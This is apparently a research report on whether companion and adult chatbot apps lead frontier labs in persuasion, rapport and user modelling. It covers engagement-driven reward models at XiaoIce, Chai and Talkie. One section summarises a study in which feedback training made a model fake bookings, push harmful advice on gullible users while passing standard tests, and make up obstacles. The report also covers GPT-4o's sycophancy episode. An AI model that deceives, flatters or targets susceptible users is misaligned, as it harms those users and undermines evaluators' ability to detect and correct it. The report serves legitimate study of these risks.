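# Do companion, dating and adult apps develop socially persuasive AI before the frontier labs?

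## The question and the three capabilities it covers

Companion apps are chatbot products built around a lasting relationship with a character. Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie are among the best known. People use them for friendship, romance, role-play and sexual conversation, and the companies that run them depend on users coming back. The frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of the models behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

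The forecasting question is whether companion, dating and adult apps or the frontier labs will be first to develop AI that can persuade people, win their affection and build up knowledge of them over months. Anyone who tests only frontier models is assuming that new capabilities appear there first. If that is wrong for social capabilities, testers will find them only after many people have already encountered them in a low-scrutiny niche, meaning a consumer market whose AI products get little outside testing, press attention or regulation relative to their use.

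It is not fully settled how well companion apps fit that description. They get some scrutiny. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reported that Character.AI had settled several lawsuits brought by families of children who died or were harmed, and California and New York now define companion chatbots in law. Late discovery would still be harmful, because some effects may build slowly. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on the effects of prolonged chatbot use, argues that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than other kinds.

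### Persuasion, rapport and user modelling

Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through conversation, measured against a control group of similar people who did not have that conversation. If a driver who opposes a congestion charge discusses it with a chatbot and comes away mildly in favour, that alone would be weak evidence of persuasion, because opinions drift and people answer the same question differently on different days. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had thousands of UK adults rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. They measured persuasion as the average final rating among people the chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average final rating in the control group. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's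 GPT-4o, the difference was almost 12 points.

Rapport-building is behaviour that makes a user feel liked, understood or attached. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera (a pseudonym), who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. She told Tait, "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," but by November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude had exchanged declarations of love.

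Chatbots help produce such bonds through simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists these as relationship-seeking behaviour. A researcher can score this behaviour from the chatbot's text alone, but has to ask or watch users to find out whether they have become attached.

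Long-term user modelling means storing and inferring facts about a user across sessions and using them to shape later replies. In a simple example, a chatbot leaves nuts out of a recipe in October because the user mentioned an allergy in March. Personalisation is a wider term for adapting replies to information about the individual. It doesn't require long-term memory, since the information can come from a form the user filled in five minutes ago. Much of the experimental evidence concerns this short-term personalisation, and it is easy to overinterpret.

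### The products, from ELIZA to Grok's companions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first well-known chatbot in January 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in the typed sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces back together by a fixed rule. For example, it turned "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Weizenbaum made the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if ignorant of the world. The person typing assumes the questions have some purpose, which helps "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood". Users could therefore feel a form of rapport, most of which they supplied themselves, decades before machine learning could produce a conversation.

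*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes the chatbots that followed Eliza, including Parry (1972), which simulated a paranoid person, and Alice (1995), whose scripts users could customise. Task assistants such as Apple's Siri (2011) came next, and they aim to finish the job and end the conversation as quickly as they can.

Microsoft took the opposite aim with XiaoIce, which it launched in China in May 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, described the goal as a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. The software kept a profile of each active user, and an example in the paper describes a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman interested in singing and music. When a conversation flagged, the system ranked possible new topics partly by what the profile suggested the user would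 like. Zhou and colleagues reported 660 million users, though Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, notes that nobody has audited the figure. XiaoIce does not fit well with the usual picture of a niche app getting ahead of large companies, since Microsoft is one of the largest technology companies in the world.

Replika followed in 2017. According to Rijo, its founder had earlier trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. Its main attraction was characters that users write themselves. By May 2026 it had more than twenty million monthly users and eighteen million characters.

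Companies that make general-purpose assistants have since moved both towards companionship and away from it. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to its assistant Grok. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* described two of them: Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudy, a rude red panda. OpenAI announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that avoids romantic language and implied feelings.

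People can still use an ordinary assistant as a companion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, cites research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with non-companion systems through productivity work, much as Vera did. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how people use it.

Dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, by contrast, sell introductions to other people. They can use AI to rank possible matches or draft messages. Users also get help from chatbots outside the apps. Global News' *AI chatbots are helping people communicate with dating partners* (2026) covers people who ask chatbots for help with what to write to a partner. The words are meant to charm the partner rather than the chatbot's user, and the partner may not know that software helped write them.

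Adult chat services sell flirtation and sexual role-play with an AI character, often with a subscription that unlocks explicit material. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) found 49 romantic or sexual services among the 103 dedicated companion platforms it examined. Rijo puts the revenue of 214 romantic and adult apps at $162.8 million for the first half of 2026.

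### How developers train and test a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves, so developers can turn the same starting model into a coding helper or a companion character who acts like a jealous boyfriend. One simple method is to train the model to imitate examples of good conversations.

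Another method uses a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well each candidate reply will serve a goal the developer has chosen. The goal can be the approval of human raters or, as at the companion app Chai, signs that the user will keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues chose persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far people's opinions had moved, so that it could predict that movement from the dialogue so far. In later conversations, the chatbot generated at least twelve possible replies at every turn, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is called best-of-N selection. It doesn't change the chatbot's own training, so a developer can add it to a model that someone else built.

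Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change works. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare what the two groups do. In a one-month test at XiaoIce, the topic-ranking component raised the company's main measure, the average number of conversation turns per session, by half a turn.

Some figures reported as A/B test results are less reliable than others. Zhou and colleagues also say an A/B test showed the value of their empathy component, which tracked the user's mood and opinions. Conversation length did not change significantly, but active users on the platform Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The paper gives no figure for users without the component to compare with this rise. Publicity or a promotion could have caused much of it.

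The result does show that talking longer and coming back are separate outcomes. Retention is the share of new users still active a given number of days after their first use. If 100 people install an app on Monday and 20 are using it 30 days later, its 30-day retention is 20%. Engagement optimisation, which means training or selecting replies so that users talk longer or return more often, can raise one measure while lowering the other. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation but drive people away afterwards. Useful skills like booking a ticket shorten the conversation but make people more likely to return.

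An A/B test is one kind of randomised experiment. Academic researchers run others, and they can measure outcomes of less commercial interest, such as loneliness or political opinion. Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activations along a scale from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to a version. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a companion app may already be lonelier than others, and researchers who simply compared users with non-users would attribute that difference to the app. It also makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, since nobody picked their chatbot or designed its character.

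### Where the capabilities come apart

Experiments give reason to doubt that social skill is a single ability, or that a chatbot people fall in love with must also be able to talk them into anything. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm, relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot left participants about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than cold versions did, but participants did not find them more helpful. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Warmth alone gave people some impression of being known, since participants whose chatbot had no access to their history rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

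Persuasion seems to draw on a different ability. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, and the most effective was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience, did worse than the plain instruction. Using personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. A product whose replies are affectionate but contain few facts could therefore be very hard to leave and still be poor at changing political views.

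These results come from short political conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they cannot show how a chatbot would influence someone who had talked to it every night for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like chatbots, argues that once users see a system as a friend or partner, its apparent concern can influence them toward a product or an ideology. This further claim is plausible and would link rapport to persuasion in the setting that companion apps provide, but it needs evidence from people who have such a bond.

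### What "mature first" can mean

A capability is first demonstrated when somebody shows it working, even for a handful of people. Crude systems count under this definition, so older systems have an advantage. XiaoIce's user profiles, for example, are an early demonstration of user modelling, whatever their quality.

First deployment at scale means ordinary use by large numbers of people. Much depends on who is counted, because companionship can be a minor use of a general-purpose assistant and still involve more people than a dedicated companion app does. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about the past year. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used products designed for companionship.

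The highest measured level belongs to the system that scores best on a common test at a given date. This meaning is the hardest to apply because it requires running the same test on the apps and the labs' models. An untested app has no measured level, which doesn't mean its level is low. The lead can also change with each new model.

The answer can depend on what "before" means, even for a single capability. A small companion company might be the first to demonstrate a new kind of memory, while a company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users might be the first to put it into wide use. The best score on a persuasion test might come from a model that academics trained for an experiment and never released. First demonstration probably matters most for early warning. Scale matters for estimating how many people are exposed, and the highest level of capability, even if reached only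 in a laboratory, matters for forecasting the worst that a determined actor could do.

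## Why niche apps might lead, and why they might not

### The case for a niche lead

Companion apps might lead because their income depends on users enjoying their characters. Character.AI lets people chat for free but earns most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription with faster replies and voice calls, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. A subscriber who tires of a character can cancel, so the company has a direct reason to make its characters more appealing. A company that sells a coding assistant has less reason to make it personable, because most of its customers will stay if the code works.

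Every conversation also yields a training signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals that Meta tried when it trained its AI characters, such as whether the user answered within ten minutes or reacted with a "love" emoji. Companies get this information without paying anyone to rate replies. A general-purpose assistant may collect far more of it, but much of it will come from conversations about spreadsheets and homework.

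Users of companion apps also expect a character to ask about their day, flirt or act jealous, so developers can try all of this openly. The same behaviour in an office assistant would put off many customers. OpenAI dropped its erotic mode because of objections, but a ten-person company with no business customers has fewer people who might object.

Nobody has to intend the result. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) makes this point about attachment, which it calls a predictable consequence of optimising for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement.

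These incentives explain rapport-building best. They also give a companion company some reason to make its characters remember users, since people expect a friend to remember details like their sister's name. The incentive to develop persuasion is weaker, because changing someone's mind about immigration doesn't bring in subscription revenue, although talking a user out of cancelling does protect it.

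### The case against

The companies with the least to lose are mostly very small. According to data from the app-analytics company Appfigures, reproduced in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), the top 10% of companion apps earned 89% of the revenue. Only 33 had ever taken in more than $1 million, and most of the others could hardly afford a research team.

Larger companies have more computing power, staff and users, and some want engagement just as much. Meta built 15 versions of its social chat model between January 2024 and September 2025 and put the later ones into Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. They also found user signals noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements. If that holds elsewhere, free conversation data is less useful,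 and money for annotators more useful, than people who expect niche apps to lead assume.

Heavy use also has drawbacks for a small company. Someone who chats for four hours a day pays the same $9.99 as someone who chats for ten minutes, but costs much more to serve. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* puts Character.AI's revenue at about $30 million a year in July 2025, against computing costs of millions of dollars a month that rise with engagement. A subscription business therefore needs renewals more than long conversations, unless it also sells advertising. Meta, by contrast, can offer characters free inside apps that people already open every day.

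Social skill may come with general ability. A model that can follow a long conversation and work out what an ambiguous message means should be a better companion, even if its developer had customer support in mind. Many small firms build on models that larger companies have released, so they would inherit these improvements. They could still take the lead, though, because they can adapt those models.

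Much of the disagreement is about whether AI needs training aimed at social goals to develop strong social skill. If it does, the companies willing to do that training will lead, and small companion companies may be the most willing. If social skill comes with general ability, the frontier labs will have it even if they don't want it.

### What training on user feedback did in simulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how little it takes for the incentive to work. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid replies like those in the worst-rated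 sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings. In the first, users who liked to hear approval told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. In the second, a booking assistant's software returned an error that the user could not see. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

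Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant learned to announce bookings it had not made. The therapy chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin would help him impress a restaurant critic.

Not all real users would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful plans, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model also saw a short profile of each user, which hinted that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests did not detect this. For example, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after on one test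 of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

In further runs, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers changed the clues to which ones were. Harmful replies to gameable users reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. The model could learn to target people by their favourite colour if colour predicted who was gameable. When the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, the model had to rely on the conversation alone and made more mistakes. It was harmful in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues add in the 2025 conference version that targeting depends partly on how easily a model can recognise susceptible users.

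Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by warning a festival-goer that subtitles can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole.

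These percentages don't measure how often real chatbots manipulate people, because the researchers decided what the users would reward. They also set up the risky-advice conversations so that the harmful choice turned out to be enjoyable. The study does show that a small model and a simple training method are enough to produce manipulation. This supports the niche argument, since any companion company could afford both, but the finding applies equally to large companies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users.

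Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This suggests a link between such training and harm, but few companies reveal how they train their models, so it is hard to know what to compare these platforms with.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, a follow-up by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (November 2026), found a different result when the model could not tell what each user wanted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

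The original model cleared 34% of the people Reddit had blamed, and that share rose by three or four percentage points for every ten points of validation-seekers in the training population. Asking for honesty barely reduced the effect. Training raised the share of at-fault posters cleared by 11 points when they asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. The trained models distinguished posters Reddit had blamed from those it hadn't as well as the original did, but they were more likely to clear both.

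When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model adjusted its judgments to the user. It cleared at least 96% of users seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of them were more likely than the models they were built from to clear at-fault users who had asked for honesty.

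The two studies suggest that the kind of harm to expect depends on how much an app knows about its users. An app that knows little may become too agreeable with everyone, while one that keeps detailed profiles could single out susceptible users. Both studies used small models and simulated people, so applying their results to real products is still a guess.

### Did pornography really drive new technology?

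People who expect adult apps to lead can point to history. Benes's *How porn has been secretly behind the rise of the internet* credits pornography with helping to popularise video recorders, online shopping and streaming.

Pornography was not the reason VHS beat Sony's Betamax, although in the most famous version of the story Sony lost because it kept pornography off its tapes. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) attributes the result mainly to manufacturing. Betamax came out first, in 1975, and took 58% of the market up to 1977. JVC, which launched VHS in 1976, then won over more manufacturers, and its parent company Matsushita was very good at mass production. Video rental shops later added to the VHS lead by stocking the more common format. The Skeptic's *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars* also rejects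 the pornography story, as did the writer Patchen Barss, who blamed Betamax's one-hour tapes, according to Digital Trends.

The more modest claim that pornography helped home video spread holds up well. According to research by Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology, summarised in American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, explicit tapes reached the shops in 1977, a year before Hollywood films. Over the next few years they made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold, but by the mid-1980s their share had fallen below a quarter. Early buyers mattered because there were so few of them. Barss notes that fewer than 1% of American households owned a video recorder in 1979. Coopersmith's *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000) finds that pornography also played a significant role in spreading other technologies, including camcorders and Minitel, a French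 online network that predated the web.

The evidence on online payment is thinner, but it shows more than early demand. American Heritage credits pornographers with some of the systems that verify online transactions, though it doesn't say which. It also describes heavy investment in live video streaming. One company, Virtual Dreams, put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into improving its interactive technology. This shows strong early demand for streaming, but it doesn't establish whether adult sites solved the main technical problems first.

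Pornography supplied early customers for home video recorders, but other companies developed the technology. Ampex, a Californian company, invented the video recorder for broadcasters in 1956, and Japanese electronics companies spent much of the next two decades making it small and cheap enough for homes. If chatbots follow the same pattern, adult and companion apps will be early, heavy users of models from larger companies. They could then be the first to deploy a social capability widely without being the first to create it. These stories also suffer from some selection bias, because technologies that pornographers adopted and everyone else ignored are less likely to be written about.

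### Does disruptive innovation fit?

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, coined the term "disruptive innovation" in a 1997 book, according to Fortune (2015). Its meaning is narrower than most people think. Established companies improve their products for their most profitable customers and neglect the others. A newcomer then either sells a cheaper, good-enough product to customers who don't need all the improvements, or creates a market among people who weren't buying. It improves its product until it can take the established companies' main customers.

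*What is disruptive innovation* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) uses photocopiers as its standard example. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations while school librarians made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s, newcomers sold small personal copiers to customers like these librarians, then gradually moved into Xerox's main market. Uber doesn't fit the paper's definition of disruptive because it started neither with low-end customers nor with people the taxi market didn't yet serve.

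Companion apps fit the first part of this story fairly well. Many of their users want company rather than help with work, so the apps may have created a new market. But large companies did not neglect it. Microsoft released XiaoIce before Replika launched, and Meta and xAI have since followed. The last stage, in which companion companies start to win over people who use ChatGPT or Claude for work, is also missing. The clearest movement so far has been assistant companies entering companionship.

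The theory is about which companies win customers, not which ones develop a technique first. A companion app could be the first to develop a new way of building rapport and still go bankrupt a year later.

### Three hypotheses

The arguments leave three possibilities. If commercial pressure and permissive users matter most, the niche apps lead, and the frontier labs learn from what the app developers discover. If general ability matters most, the frontier labs lead, and the apps improve mainly when they get a better underlying model. The two groups might also develop in parallel, using similar published methods and responding to similar pressures, so that neither stays ahead for long.

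Each hypothesis can be true of one capability and false of another. For example, companion apps might lead in rapport while frontier labs lead in persuasion. Dates are the easiest evidence to find, but they are especially easy to misread because a small company may use a method for years without publishing it. The transfer of a model or method between labs and apps is more informative when it is followed by a measured change, such as a jump in an app's scores soon after it adopts a new model.

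| Hypothesis | Dates | Measured levels | Direction of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche first | Apps demonstrate and deploy the capability clearly before the labs | Apps beat the labs' current models on the same test | Methods, data and staff move mainly from apps to labs |
| Frontier first | Labs' models show it first, and apps follow after adopting newer models | Labs' models score higher, and apps improve when their underlying model does | Models and methods move mainly from labs to apps |
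| Parallel development | Both show it within months of each other, in no consistent order | Scores are close, or the lead keeps changing | Transfer runs both ways, or both draw on the same published research |

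## How developers have trained chatbots to keep people talking

In 2018, Microsoft published its approach to training chatbots to hold people's attention, five years before Chai published a cheaper one that almost any app could copy. Small companion companies therefore did not invent the practice. Developers' papers are the best evidence on this training, because only developers can see both how a chatbot was trained and what users did afterwards.

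### XiaoIce's target

Microsoft's main measure for XiaoIce was the average number of conversation turns per session. The first version averaged 5 turns in May 2014, the third averaged 19 in August 2015, and the fourth reached 23 a year later, a figure Shum and colleagues had reported by January 2018. Zhou and colleagues report that conversations between people averaged only 9 turns in Microsoft's own user study. Better replies probably don't explain the whole rise, because XiaoIce also gained voice and image features and moved onto new platforms, and people who enjoyed long chats were more likely to stay.

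For each message, XiaoIce collected hundreds of possible replies, and a ranking model scored them. Developers trained the ranking model on 50,000 hand-labelled dialogues. A reply scored 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive the conversation forward. About 70% of the replies XiaoIce sent came from its own earlier conversations.

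In one of the published examples, a user complains of stomach pain. The reply "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. The second reply is warmer, but its only suggestion for the pain is more chatting.

To train its chatbot to comment on photographs, Microsoft used 28 million images with six comments each. It labeled the better comments automatically, rating them by how often users followed up on them. In an A/B test, the photo feature doubled the number of turns in conversations that contained images. Microsoft was therefore learning from whether users respond, the central idea of Chai's method, in at least one component years before Chai published.

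XiaoIce's empathy component worked in three steps. It first rewrote the user's message to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of a singer. Classifiers then estimated the user's topic, intention, emotion and opinion, and the software added what it had stored about the user. Finally, it chose qualities for the reply, such as staying on the same topic and sounding positive, and the ranking model favoured candidates that had them. The evidence for this component is some of the weakest for any part of XiaoIce, because no comparison group was reported for its A/B test.

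Microsoft also limited the length of the conversations it was trying to extend. One text conversation in its logs lasted more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, Microsoft ended each session after 30 minutes so that they would have to take a break.

### Chai's reward model

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional people, adapted a method that OpenAI had published the year before. OpenAI had paid people to rank a model's replies, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to improve the original model. Chai trained its reward model on its users' ordinary behaviour instead of rankings from paid raters.

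The researchers started with GPT-J 6B, a freely available language model. It has six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. The researchers trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature because standard conversation data had made it bland.

They then needed a large number of replies with labels that said whether each one was engaging. Irvine and colleagues used what they call pseudo-labels, which came from three things users did:

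- The user sent another message, which counted in the reply's favour.
- The user pressed a button to regenerate the reply, which counted against it.
- The user gave the reply between one and four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

The simplest version of the first label gives the final reply in a conversation a 0 and every earlier reply a 1. Giving the last two replies a 0 worked better. These labels are often wrong, since a user might stop for a reason unrelated to the reply, such as a bus arriving. But they cost nothing to collect, and Chai had 50 million examples, enough for many of these errors to average out.

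The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. The researchers trained it to estimate

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, history)

where r is a possible reply, "history" is the conversation so far, and y is 1 if the reply counts as engaging and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.9 means that the model expects a reply like this one to succeed nine times out of ten.

The last stage was best-of-N selection. Chai generated four replies with GPT-J and used the one the reward model scored highest. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the same method for political persuasion.

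If a user mentions being tired, the four candidate replies might include "Sleep well!" and "Wait, you never told me what your sister said." People seldom answer a goodnight, so a reward model trained on whether users reply would probably score the second reply higher. This could keep people up at night even if nobody at the company intended it.

Conversations were about 7% longer with eight candidate replies than with four, and about 14% longer with sixteen. But each doubling also doubled the cost of generating replies, and conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers deliberately added a one-second delay. They kept the number of candidates at four.

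### What Chai's tests found

Chai ran two kinds of A/B test. Shorter ones followed new and existing users for about twelve hours and measured the length of their conversations. Longer ones followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and also measured retention. One of the longer tests compared three reward models, each trained to predict a different thing, against a baseline without one.

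| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 new users had stayed for thirty days before, a 30% increase would raise that to 13. The margins of error are about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined model's lead over the model that predicted regeneration is uncertain.

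The second row shows the most surprising result. A reward model that learned to avoid replies people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as the model trained to get users to answer. A company that looked only at conversation length would have passed over the model that was better for retention. This result fits Zhou and colleagues' warning about bland replies.

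In their summary, Irvine and colleagues say the method made conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. These two gains came from different experiments, since the model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The largest increase in length that the main text describes is 54%, from a test that combined a reward model with a better starting model. The paper also has unfinished passages, some with "X%" in place of a result. I would put little weight on the exact figures, but the general finding is more convincing because several randomised tests found effects in the same direction.

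Users' ratings were less useful for training than their behavior. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, which left the reward model little to learn from. When the researchers trained it to predict four-star ratings, conversations became only 1.2% longer, well within the margin of error. Training it to predict ratings of at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than producing excellent ones.

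Reward models trained on more data kept people talking longer. The researchers used between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, a benefit that had not levelled off at 24 million. With that many examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although part of this came from a change in how the researchers formatted the input. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

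This helps companies with many users and little money, because they can collect conversations more cheaply than they can train a large model. Chai also released its data, so other developers could build on it. But if data matters most, the advantage goes to whoever has the most relevant conversations, and that could easily be a large company that decides to offer chatbot characters.

### Why a small improvement makes conversations much longer

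A gain of 70% sounds as if the chatbot must have become dramatically better company. Simple arithmetic shows why it need not have. Suppose that after each message the user has the same chance, p, of sending another. Every conversation has a first message, a share p of conversations have a second, a share p² have a third, and so on. The average number of messages is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

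If users answer 90% of a chatbot's replies, the average conversation has 10 messages. If they answer 94.1%, it has about 17, or 70% more. Someone who read a few transcripts from each version could easily miss about four extra answers per 100 replies, and so could a safety test that evaluates one reply at a time.

The same improvement has much less effect when conversations are short. If p rises from 50% to 54.1%, the average goes from 2 messages to about 2.2, a gain of 9%. A company whose users already talk for a long time gains far more from slightly more engaging replies than one whose users ask a question and leave. Companion apps therefore have a stronger reason to do this kind of training, whatever their technical skill.

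The formula is only a rough guide to how small changes accumulate, because a real user's chance of continuing isn't constant. Users may get bored, run out of time or become more absorbed as a story develops.

### Chai's small models against GPT-3.5

Chai later compared its own models with one from a frontier lab. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three small models, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The app picked one at random for each reply. Each model's input included the others' earlier replies in the conversation, so it tended to adopt some of their style.

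The researchers gave different groups of new users the blend, one of its three small models, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and followed them for thirty days. Each small model alone did worse than GPT-3.5 on engagement, but the blend did better on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation.

This is direct evidence for the hypothesis that niche apps lead, at least in keeping people talking, but the comparison was uneven. Lu and colleagues trained the small models on conversations and used a reward model to select their replies, but they don't describe doing either for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so Chai did not beat the best model available. The size of the experiment is unclear too, because the paper reports at least 10,000 users per group in the text but 5,000 in a caption. The result still supports the view that training aimed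 at social goals matters, because small models with that training beat a much larger one that apparently lacked it.

### Talkie and Character.AI

MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops Talkie, has moved away from relying on raw user behaviour. It explains in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that until mid-2024 it judged new models mainly by A/B tests of how long people stayed with the app, how long their sessions lasted and how many turns they took. The company describes this practice as common in the industry.

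MiniMax's A/B tests were slow, often taking a week or more, and loyal users made the results harder to interpret. Many had a long history with a character, and when MiniMax changed the underlying model, even to a better one, the character no longer sounded right to them. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old version. An A/B test with such users partly measures their attachment to the previous model.

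MiniMax responded by building its own benchmark. Two simulated speakers talk for 100 turns, and another model looks for mistakes, such as a character who forgets a relationship or keeps chatting with someone who has walked away. Another mistake is "AI Silence", a reply without a "hook" that invites the user to answer. So after moving away from A/B tests, MiniMax still treated keeping the conversation going as part of a good reply.

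MiniMax trains its models on feedback from a large team of annotators who use the app as stand-ins for ordinary users. It records which replies they regenerate or like and how long they stay, then tries to remove misleading patterns, such as differences between times of day. Session length predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns, XiaoIce's main measure, was a weaker and noisier predictor. Training on unfiltered feedback had pushed models towards clickbait or made them all sound alike.

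MiniMax's model came first overall on the company's benchmark, which means little because MiniMax designed the test. The model's fifth place in storytelling is more interesting because it is less flattering. In that category, MiniMax praised Google's Gemini for its vocabulary and Anthropic's Claude for moving the plot along. General-purpose models can evidently do parts of this job very well without a companion company's data.

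Character.AI has revealed less about its training. The company said it had adapted other developers' models using feedback from its community and that engagement had risen, according to Pinkston (2025) in *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*. Blockchain News reports that the safety training for Character.AI's own Kaiju models included reinforcement learning on user feedback. Neither account is detailed enough to show whether the company trained for longer conversations. Nie and colleagues call the methods of both Character.AI and Replika "opaque".

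### How user feedback helped make ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI, a frontier lab, ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, a general-use product. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday, staff could see that something had gone wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

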